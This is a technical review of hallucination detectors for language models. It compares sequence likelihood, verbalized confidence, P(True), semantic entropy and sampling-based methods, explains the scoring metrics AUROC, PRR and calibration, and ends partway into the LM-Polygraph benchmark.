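# Sequence likelihood and verbalized confidence as baselines for hallucination detection in language models

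## How detectors are scored and what the simple scores measure

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. There is no agreed definition of the term. In practice, each study applies it to whatever its grading procedure marks as wrong or unsupported, and studies differ on whether a refusal to answer counts. A hallucination detector is any procedure that gives an answer a score, with higher scores for answers that are more likely to be wrong. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software library of detectors, describes their main use, in which a system withholds the answers with the highest scores and passes those questions to a person or a stronger model.

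Some hallucination detectors take almost no extra work. A program reads off the probability that the model gave to its own answer, or a user asks the model how sure it is. Other detectors take more work. A program draws many answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree, or researchers train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Papers on these more demanding detectors usually report a gain over the simple ones. How much that gain matters depends on how the researchers measured it, so this section begins with how detectors are scored.

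### From a question to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far, including the question, and computes a number $z_v$ (a logit) for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, which may hold tens of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

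*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from a text to a probability distribution over the next token. The surrounding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token produces the greedy answer. Drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability produces a sample, so two samples for the same question can differ. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 as the first token and "Sydney" 0.25. The greedy answer is always Canberra, while about a quarter of the samples begin with Sydney.

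To test a detector, researchers have a model answer questions with known answers, often from TriviaQA, a collection of question-answer pairs gathered by trivia enthusiasts. A grader, which may be a simple rule or another language model, compares each answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong. The detector scores each answer without access to the reference, and a metric measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

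The grader needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call it the correctness function and sort existing ones into three groups: word overlap with the reference, similarity of numerical text representations, and judgment by a language model. Many graders return a grade between 0 and 1, so researchers have to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. For ROUGE-L, an overlap measure based on the longest shared sequence of words, Santilli and colleagues list some studies that used 0.5 and others that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the answer contains the whole reference but only one of its six words matches, so its balanced ROUGE-L grade is 0.29. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore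 label this correct answer a hallucination, while a cut-off of 0.1 would not.

### Sequence likelihood

The simplest detector uses the probability of the answer as a whole. Each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so the probability of the answer is the product of the token probabilities. In the notation of Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, with question $x$ and answer $y$ of $L$ tokens:

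$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

The sequence likelihood, $P(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in its answer. In practice, the score is its negative logarithm, $-\sum_l \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$, which is easier to handle than a product of many small numbers and rises as the answer becomes less likely. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, use $1 - P(y \mid x)$ and call it maximum sequence probability (MSP). Santilli and colleagues use $-P(y \mid x)$. All three versions rank answers in the same order, and most of the metrics below depend only on that order.

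Every factor in the product is at most 1, so an extra token can lower the likelihood and can never raise it. Long answers look doubtful partly because they are long. The usual correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *MARS* (2024) writes as

$$\tilde{P}(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)^{1/L}$$

This is the length-normalized likelihood. Perplexity is its reciprocal, so papers that report perplexity rank answers the same way. *MARS* points out that the normalized quantity is no longer a probability distribution over answers.

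Two invented answers show how much the choice can matter.

| | Three tokens: 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | Ten tokens at 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Negative log | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.11 |

The ten-token answer is slightly more doubtful by sequence likelihood, but the three-token answer is much more doubtful by normalized likelihood. The phrase "we compared against the model's probability" in a study could refer to either score, and researchers still disagree about whether to normalize.

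Both scores measure how probable a particular string of words was, which is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. A model may spread its probability over several wordings of one fact. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Each wording takes probability away from the other, so neither looks certain even if the model puts nearly all its probability on the same man. Semantic entropy, the best-known elaborate detector, groups sampled answers by meaning for this reason. A model may also give high probability to a falsehood, such as a popular misconception. Sampling does not help much there, since the samples will mostly repeat the same mistake.

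Mean token entropy is a related score. It averages the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, over the steps of the answer. Unlike likelihood, it also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, its likelihood is 0.5 however the remaining probability is distributed, but the entropy is 0.69 if one other token has all of the remainder and 2.65 if fifty other tokens have 0.01 each.

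### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its text. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested several prompts for eliciting it. In the one-stage version, the model gives its best guess and, in the same reply, a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. In the two-stage version, the model answers first and gives the probability in response to a second message. In other variants, it gives several guesses with a probability for each, or uses a phrase such as "almost certain" instead of a number. These phrases must be converted to numbers, and Tian and colleagues took their conversion table from a survey of 123 people on social media. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead spaces its phrases, from "very low" to "very high", evenly between 0 and 1.

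P(True) also questions the model, but its score is a token probability rather than something the model writes in reply. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the method, show the model a question and a proposed answer, list the options (A) True and (B) False, and measure the probability of option (A) as the next token. This gives a continuous score even where the model would always write "True".

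P(True) refers to several procedures that require different amounts of computation and human grading. Kadavath and colleagues found that with no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. They got better results from prompts with up to twenty worked examples, which people must grade beforehand, and from prompts that also list five sampled answers to the same question for comparison. The version with sampled answers is a sampling-based detector, since the model must generate five answers before making a judgment. A reported comparison with P(True) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the paper ran.

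### AUROC

The most common metric for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve itself is dispensable, because the area has a simpler meaning. Santilli and colleagues write it as

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\; h_j = 0)$$

where $g$ is the detector's uncertainty score and $h$ is the grader's label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In words: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the wrong one has the higher score. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Ties count as half.

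Suppose a detector gives two right answers scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The right answer at 0.2 scores below both wrong answers, so both of its pairs are in the correct order. The right answer at 0.6 scores below 0.9 but above 0.5, so only one of its pairs is. Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

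The number does not depend on what share of the answers is wrong, and computing it does not require choosing a cut-off for rejection. However, it can make a detector look better than it is at the cut-off someone actually uses. If a system built on these four scores rejects the more doubtful half, it removes the answers at 0.6 and 0.9 and keeps those at 0.2 and 0.5. One of the two remaining answers is wrong, so the error rate is the same as before.

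Some papers use "AUC" for a measure other than AUROC. Tian and colleagues use it for the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. This area can't be compared with an AUROC from another paper, because it rises when the model gets better at the questions, even if the detector does not change.

### PRR

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, measures directly what rejection buys. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs* (2026) lays out the steps for a set of $n$ outputs. Sort the outputs from least to most uncertain. For each share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, remove that share from the uncertain end and take the average quality of what is left. Plot this average against $\alpha$ and compute the area under the curve. Then place the area on a scale between two reference curves, one for rejection in random order and one for an oracle that always removes the worst remaining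 output:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{detector}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means the detector matches the oracle, 0 means it does no better than random removal, and a negative value means it discards the good outputs first.

In the AUROC example, if right answers have quality 1 and wrong answers 0, the average quality of the four answers is 0.50. Removing the answer scored 0.9 raises the average to 0.67, removing the one scored 0.6 lowers it to 0.50, and removing the one scored 0.5 leaves a single right answer, for an average of 1.00. The mean of these four averages is 0.67. The oracle's averages are 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.79, and random removal stays at 0.50 on average. The PRR is therefore (0.67 − 0.50)/(0.79 − 0.50), which is 0.57 using unrounded means.

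Malinin and Gales describe a second version of PRR. Its rejection curve shows the average over all outputs after a human has replaced each rejected one with the correct output. With right-or-wrong labels, this version equals exactly 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.50 here. The same four scores have a PRR of 0.57 or 0.50 depending on the version, a difference as large as some reported gains. It is therefore safest to compare PRR figures within one study.

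Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR to AUROC because PRR can use graded quality scores directly. AUROC requires a cut-off between good and bad outputs, and they find that the choice of cut-off in the literature has been quite arbitrary. Avoiding the cut-off is a real advantage for translation and summarization, where most outputs are partly good, but it matters less for short factual questions.

### Ranking and calibration

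AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration instead measures whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It is usually summarized by the expected calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues compute this error by sorting predictions into ten equally filled bins and averaging the absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Tian and colleagues average squared gaps, so this is another case where papers use the same name for different calculations.

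A detector can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or be well calibrated but rank them poorly. Suppose a detector scores four answers, giving the two right ones confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 and the two wrong ones 0.97 and 0.96. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but anyone who trusts the numbers will be almost certain that two false answers are true. Another detector gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its calibration error is zero because half the answers are right, but it can't help anyone decide which ones to reject. Tian and colleagues make this point about constant 50% guesses in a footnote, and so they report other measures alongside calibration error. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, which depends on both calibration and ranking.

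Bad calibration is often easy to fix by rescaling the scores, and any rescaling that keeps their order leaves the AUROC and the PRR unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues examined a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that uses people's preferences to shape a model into an assistant. Its probabilities looked badly overconfident, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate evaluations. For a choice between two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71, so their order stays the same. Vashurin and colleagues get a similar effect by fitting an increasing function that maps raw scores to expected quality on a held-out set. The PRR barely changes in their results, as expected. Rescaling of this kind can't fix a bad ranking, because it leaves the order unchanged.

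Tian and colleagues concluded that for assistants such as GPT-4, verbalized confidence is typically better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. This result is weaker evidence for verbalized confidence in hallucination detection than it first appears, because a detector has to rank wrong answers above right ones. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.074 to 0.049 when the model stated its confidence in the one-stage format. But the area under the accuracy curve also fell, from 0.915 to 0.839, so the better calibrated score was worse for choosing which answers to keep. Part of that drop may come from the answers rather than the confidences, since the two methods did not answer in the same way. The comparison also did not use sequence likelihood. Several of the models were closed and did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per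 question, took the most common answer, and used its frequency as the "model probability".

### What each detector needs

Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. Text is always available. Token probabilities are available for any model run on one's own machine and from some commercial services. Internal states, the activations inside the network as it processes a text, are normally available only for models with public weights. Labelled data means answers that a grader has already marked right or wrong.

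| Detector | Access | Model calls beyond writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, normalized likelihood | Token probabilities | None |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of all, or the top few, tokens at each step | None |
| Verbalized confidence, one-stage | Text | None |
| Verbalized confidence, two-stage | Text | One short call |
| P(True), basic form | Token probabilities | One short call |
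| Agreement among samples | Text | Several full answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and in the standard form token probabilities | Several full answers, plus a second model that compares meanings |
| Trained probe | Internal states and labelled answers | None, after training |

Sampling-based methods usually generate between five and ten answers per question; Villani and colleagues put the minimum for consistency methods at five. Comparing the answers takes further computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other takes up to 90 runs of the comparison model, though that model is small compared with the one being tested. For a service that answers millions of questions a day, a tenfold increase in generation is hard to justify for a small gain in AUROC.

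A trained probe, by contrast, takes almost no compute to run but needs labelled answers for training. Santilli and colleagues use a logistic regression on the model's internal representation of the last answer token. The labels come from a grader, and the probe can learn the grader's errors.

Many papers describe a detector's access to the model only as "white-box" or "black-box", but the meanings of these terms vary between papers. Vashurin and colleagues call a method that uses token probabilities white-box, while Villani and colleagues call their own detector black-box even though it also uses them. Stating what the detector has access to avoids the confusion.

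### When a gain counts

Whenever a paper reports that an elaborate detector beats a simple score, readers need to know how much of the gain would remain if the simple score had received the same care, labels and grader.

Care in choosing and tuning baselines is easy to overlook. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies omit sequence likelihood and compare against entropy-based scores, which often do worse. Researchers who include it must still choose between raw and normalized likelihood, between the greedy answer and a random sample, and, for P(True), among prompts. If they try a dozen settings of their own method and only one of the baseline, some of the gain comes from the tuning.

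A probe trained on a thousand graded answers will probably beat a likelihood score that used none, but this is weak evidence that internal states carry extra information. A fair comparison gives the simple score the same thousand answers, if only to choose between raw and normalized likelihood or to fit a small regression on likelihood and length. Villani and colleagues show that simple scores can use labels. Their detector compares the mean and maximum token entropy of a new answer with the entropies found in answers already marked as sound. The source of the labels also matters. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends that researchers compare every detector with naive classifiers and simple linear probes, and that they tune on one dataset and test on another. Its authors knew of no detector based purely on activations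 that had been tested this way.

The grader has to be the same for both scores. It also has to be accurate, because if its errors correlate with one of the scores, for example through answer length, the comparison will systematically favour that score. The grader can be held fixed only within a single study. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination benchmarks, finds that they define and measure hallucination in substantially different ways, so an AUROC of 0.80 in one paper and 0.75 in another do not show that the first detector is better. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that ran both kinds of detector on the same answers.

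## Semantic entropy and the baselines it was first tested against

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and many later papers try to outperform it as a detector. It is based on the argument that one meaning can be worded in many ways, which is also the main reason to expect sequence likelihood to fail.

### From wordings to meanings

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model instead gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is still 0.94, although 0.9 of the probability is now on one city. Merging the two wordings lowers the entropy to 0.33. The likelihood of "Paris" is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

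The first step in computing semantic entropy is to sample about ten answers to the same question from the model. A higher sampling temperature makes these answers more varied but also less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled at 1.0 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), which presented a revised version of the method.

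Next, a second model helps to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, both are. The test includes the question, because an answer like "Canberra" isn't a claim on its own. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new group if it matches none. Ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons this way instead of 45. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to recognise entailment. Its judgements matched their own labels in 92.7% of 300 cases from TriviaQA. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead.

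The last step turns the groups into a number:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ given the question $x$. In the simplest version it is the share of the samples that fall in the group. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, naming Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The semantic entropy is then

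$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

If all ten answers name Canberra, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. If all ten name different cities, the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the highest value ten samples can give.

Farquhar and colleagues call this counting version discrete semantic entropy. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a company does not provide token probabilities. They found that it performed about as well as the standard version. However, its scores are coarse because ten answers allow only 42 combinations of group sizes. Many questions in a large test set will therefore have tied scores, including all those that score zero.

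The standard version weights each answer by its length-normalized likelihood. Suppose that likelihood is 0.9 for each Canberra answer, 0.6 for each Sydney answer and 0.3 for the Melbourne one. The group totals are then 5.4, 1.8 and 0.3. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. Semantic entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.71 because the most common answer also has the most probable tokens.

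The 2023 paper used a different formula, the plain average of $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it gives 1.34, because the one Melbourne answer counts as much as the six Canberra answers together. OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the new formula works much better. The group also found that tokenizer bugs had made its 2023 results much worse than they should have been. "Semantic entropy" can therefore refer to either formula, depending on which paper a study followed.

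OATML estimates that using semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation in total as generating a plain answer. Later researchers tried to avoid the extra computation with probes that predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states.

### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied paragraph. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was above 0.3. When they checked 200 answers by hand, this rule was right for 96% on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

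There were four main baselines. Predictive entropy averages the negative log-likelihood over the samples without grouping them, and a second version normalizes each likelihood by length. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between samples. The fourth was P(True), in the version that lists sampled answers and includes ten graded examples in the prompt. All four need several samples per question. These are some of the AUROC figures for the largest model:

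| | Semantic entropy | Length-normalized entropy | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.79 |
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy's gain over length-normalized entropy was 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA. Under stricter graders, the TriviaQA gap stayed at 0.020 or more, but the CoQA gap shrank to 0.002 when an answer had to match the reference exactly. P(True) did far worse than semantic entropy. The model may be part of the reason, since Kadavath and colleagues had developed P(True) on a 52-billion-parameter model with twenty graded examples.

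Kuhn and colleagues ran the entropy baselines at a temperature of 0.5, which suited both the baselines and semantic entropy. Earlier work had used 1.0, which probably understated the baselines' performance. The choice matters because length-normalized entropy outperformed semantic entropy at high temperatures on CoQA. Many of the samples at those temperatures were nonsense, and at 1.5 the grouping of samples by meaning was correct only 61% of the time.

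The gain in the 2024 paper was much larger. Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), NQ-Open (real Google searches), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They used 400 test questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. They withheld the supporting passages so that the models would make more mistakes, and asked for each answer in a full sentence. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

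Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations. P(True), again with sampled answers and graded examples, averaged 0.698, and length-normalized entropy averaged 0.691. A probe, a logistic regression trained on the model's final internal state, averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

A lead of 0.09 over the next best method is large, and part of it probably comes from asking for full sentences. A sentence can be paraphrased in more ways than a one-word answer, and paraphrases inflate the entropy when answers aren't grouped by meaning. But the formula, the models and the grader also changed between the two papers, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

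Farquhar and colleagues also tried the discrete version on longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people. The researchers split these into 150 claims and checked them by hand, finding 45 false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than a "self-check" in which GPT-4 judged whether the claim was likely to be true. The self-check is the closest either paper comes to verbalized confidence, but it allowed only yes or no answers. A score with two values leaves many pairs of claims tied, so this was a weak test of numerical confidence.

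### The score that was left out

The likelihood of a single answer is not among these baselines. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) point out this omission in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* and argue that the likelihood of the greedy answer is a strong baseline that takes little compute. Besides the scores above, Kuhn and colleagues tested only the margin, which is the likelihood of the most probable answer they could find minus that of the second most probable. Farquhar and colleagues list no single-answer score in their main text or methods section.

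The margin did badly, with an AUROC of 0.54 on CoQA for the 13-billion-parameter model, but it is not a substitute for likelihood. If two wordings of the right answer have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44, the margin is only 0.01, which looks like complete uncertainty, while the top answer's likelihood is a respectable 0.45. Kuhn and colleagues had to compute that likelihood to get the margin, but did not report how well likelihood performed alone.

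They did have reasons to expect little from it. One was the argument about wordings, and they also cite Jiang and colleagues (2021), who found only a weak correlation between an answer's likelihood and its correctness.

The argument about wordings is weaker when the goal is to rank answers. If paraphrases cut the likelihood of every answer in half, the order of the answers would not change, and neither would the AUROC. Paraphrases hurt the ranking only if some questions allow many more wordings than others, and they hurt it most if those are the questions the model gets right. How often this happens must depend on the length and format of the answers, so it has to be tested by experiment. Several later studies tested semantic entropy again and included the greedy answer's likelihood as a baseline.

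### SelfCheckGPT

Long passages should be especially hard for likelihood, since they contain many facts and many possible phrasings of each. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed *SelfCheckGPT* for this case. They also tested two single-answer scores, the average and the maximum of $-\log p$ over the tokens of each sentence. The average is the length-normalized likelihood in logarithmic form, so Aichberger and colleagues are mistaken when they list *SelfCheckGPT* among the papers that overlooked single-answer scores.

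In the experiment, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, finding some error in about 73% of them. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more passages on each subject, and the detector scored each original sentence by how well the extra passages supported it. The experiment tested five measures of support: similarity of numerical text representations (BERTScore), multiple-choice questions generated from the passage, word counts, an entailment model, and a language model asked whether the extra passage supported the sentence.

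For each score, the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false sentences (random guessing gets 73.0) and the rank correlation with human scores for whole passages, multiplied by 100.

| Score | Finding false sentences | Ranking passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average $-\log p$ | 83.2 | 53.9 |
| Maximum $-\log p$ | 87.5 | 55.7 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| Generated questions | 84.3 | 59.3 |
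| Rarest word among the samples | 85.6 | 64.9 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 73.8 |
| Language model as judge | 93.4 | 78.3 |

The probability of the least likely token needed no samples, yet it beat three of the five sampling methods at finding false sentences. The other two, which compared meanings more carefully, beat it at that task and, by a wide margin, at ranking passages. These results are the best early evidence for sampling because they rest on human labels and include a likelihood baseline, although they cover only one model and one kind of text.

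The best-performing method needs about 160 calls to the judge model for an average passage, because it checks each of the eight sentences against 20 samples. The judge was ChatGPT, a newer model than GPT-3, which wrote the passages. When GPT-3 judged its own text with only four samples, the rank correlation was 74.7, still far above the 55.7 for likelihood.

### Similarity instead of groups

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, which can cause errors. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some sampled answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely hallucination.

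Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, keep the degree of similarity between samples. They use the entailment model's probability for each pair as its similarity and arrange these values in a matrix. Their simplest score, degree, is an answer's average similarity to all the samples. In the Australian example, if pairs of answers that name the same city have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, each Canberra answer has a degree of 0.6, each Sydney answer 0.3 and the Melbourne answer 0.1. They score the whole question as one minus the average similarity over all pairs, which gives 0.54. Another of their scores, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the similarities. It equals 3 here, the number of groups, and takes fractional values when answers partly agree.

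Degree scores each answer separately, so it can rate a Canberra answer above a Sydney answer to the same question, whereas semantic entropy has a single value for each question. Lin and colleagues use the word "confidence" only for answer-level scores, and found that these scores usually predicted the correctness of a particular answer better than question-level scores did.

By this definition, sequence likelihood is also a confidence score, and Lin and colleagues present it as the natural one for generated text, but their main comparison leaves it out. They were mainly interested in models that provide only text, although they ran two baselines that use token probabilities, semantic entropy and P(True), on the open models.

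The evaluation used 20 samples per question, with GPT-3.5 grading the answers, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions rejected. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the degree measure scored 85.3, close to the 87.0 of an oracle, while semantic entropy scored 79.2, P(True) 65.0 and random rejection 61.2. For LLaMA 2, semantic entropy was slightly ahead of degree, 94.0 to 93.1. For OPT, P(True) scored 20.3, below random rejection at 25.8, so outperforming P(True) on that model means little.

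Work on similarity continued in 2025. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that grouping becomes less effective as models give longer one-sentence answers, because it ignores how far apart the groups are and how spread out each one is. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, arrange the samples in a tree of groups within groups and compute an entropy over the tree. They report these AUROCs, averaged over five question sets, with GPT-5-mini as the grader:

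| Model | P(True) | Length-normalized entropy | Semantic entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

SeSE scores highest on all four models, but it leads P(True) by only 0.01 on the larger Qwen model. P(True) also beats semantic entropy on three of the four models, the reverse of the 2024 result. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become competitive for more capable models. The baselines again do not include the likelihood of a single answer, although Zhao and colleagues generated a greedy answer to every question to grade it.

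They did include verbalized confidence in a test on longer texts written by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which each detector scored individual claims. Confidence that the model stated after writing the text had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, and confidence stated while writing did worse. Discrete semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.85, and SeSE between 0.81 and 0.86. In this test, sampling clearly outperformed asking the model for its confidence, at least with the two forms of prompt they tried.

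### When every sample repeats the mistake

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect a narrower class of errors than the title of their paper suggests. They call these errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may give the correct protein variant in one sample and a different variant in the next. Semantic entropy is not meant to detect mistakes that a model repeats in every sample, and its value for them is zero.

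Because their tests counted every kind of wrong answer, they regard the AUROC of 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is reasonable given their aim, but for a user who wants to catch wrong answers of any kind, 0.790 is the method's actual performance.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic Energy* that when all the samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time in some datasets. Their detector groups the samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but replaces the probabilities with the raw logits of the chosen tokens. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall level, which they argue shows how familiar the model is with a subject. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.696 with semantic entropy to 0.748 with their detector, and it rose by 0.03 to 0.06 for the other three combinations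 of model and dataset.

On the questions where all the samples agreed, Ma and colleagues' detector had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67. Semantic entropy had exactly 0.5 because it gives all these questions the same score. Any score that varies across them and carries some information would beat that. The likelihood of a single answer also varies across these questions, but Ma and colleagues ran only semantic entropy as a baseline, so their results can't show whether the raw logits add anything to that likelihood. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the token probabilities of the same samples, but still reports that hallucinations a model repeats with confidence are difficult to identify.

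## The LM-Polygraph benchmark

The early tests of semantic entropy left out the likelihood of a single answer. The papers on the LM-Polygraph software library tested this score alongside sampling-based ones, first in 2023 and then in a much larger benchmark.

In 2023, *LM-Polygraph* tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on question answering, summarization and translation. Scores based on token probabilities usually did best. For Llama 2 on CoQA, graded by ROUGE-L, likelihood had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.44, semantic entropy 0.43 and P(True) −0.08. On French-to-English translation, likelihood scored 0.45 and semantic entropy 0.39. Santilli and colleagues later argued that graders like ROUGE-L overstate how well likelihood performs, because the grades and likelihood both depend on the length of the answer.

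For the larger benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues replaced most of those graders and extended the list to 29 scores. They name Kuhn and colleagues among the researchers who neglected likelihood, which they describe as hard to beat when outputs are short.

### One protocol for 29 scores

The main part of the benchmark has seven datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average reference length (tokens) | Grader |
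|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions about a supplied text | 4 | AlignScore |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 4.3 | AlignScore |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 3 | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 128.6 | Accuracy |
| XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 30.4 | ROUGE-L, AlignScore |
| WMT14 | French-to-English translation | 32.9 | COMET, AlignScore |
| WMT19 | German-to-English translation | 33.5 | COMET, AlignScore |

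AlignScore is a trained model that rates how well one text supports another. For short questions, it checks whether the output supports the reference answer, so a correct answer isn't penalized for including an explanation. COMET, also a trained model, rates translations. The test sets have up to 2,000 items each, except for MMLU, which has 100 questions per subject.

The metric is PRR. The captions of the detailed results read "PRR 50%", which appears to mean that the rejection curves stop once half the outputs have been rejected.

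The likelihood results come from the base versions of two models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Both models are old and very small by the standards of late 2026. Vashurin and colleagues first posted the benchmark in June 2024 and published it in the journal *TACL* in 2025.

The benchmark also uses its own formula for semantic entropy:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{K} \log \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

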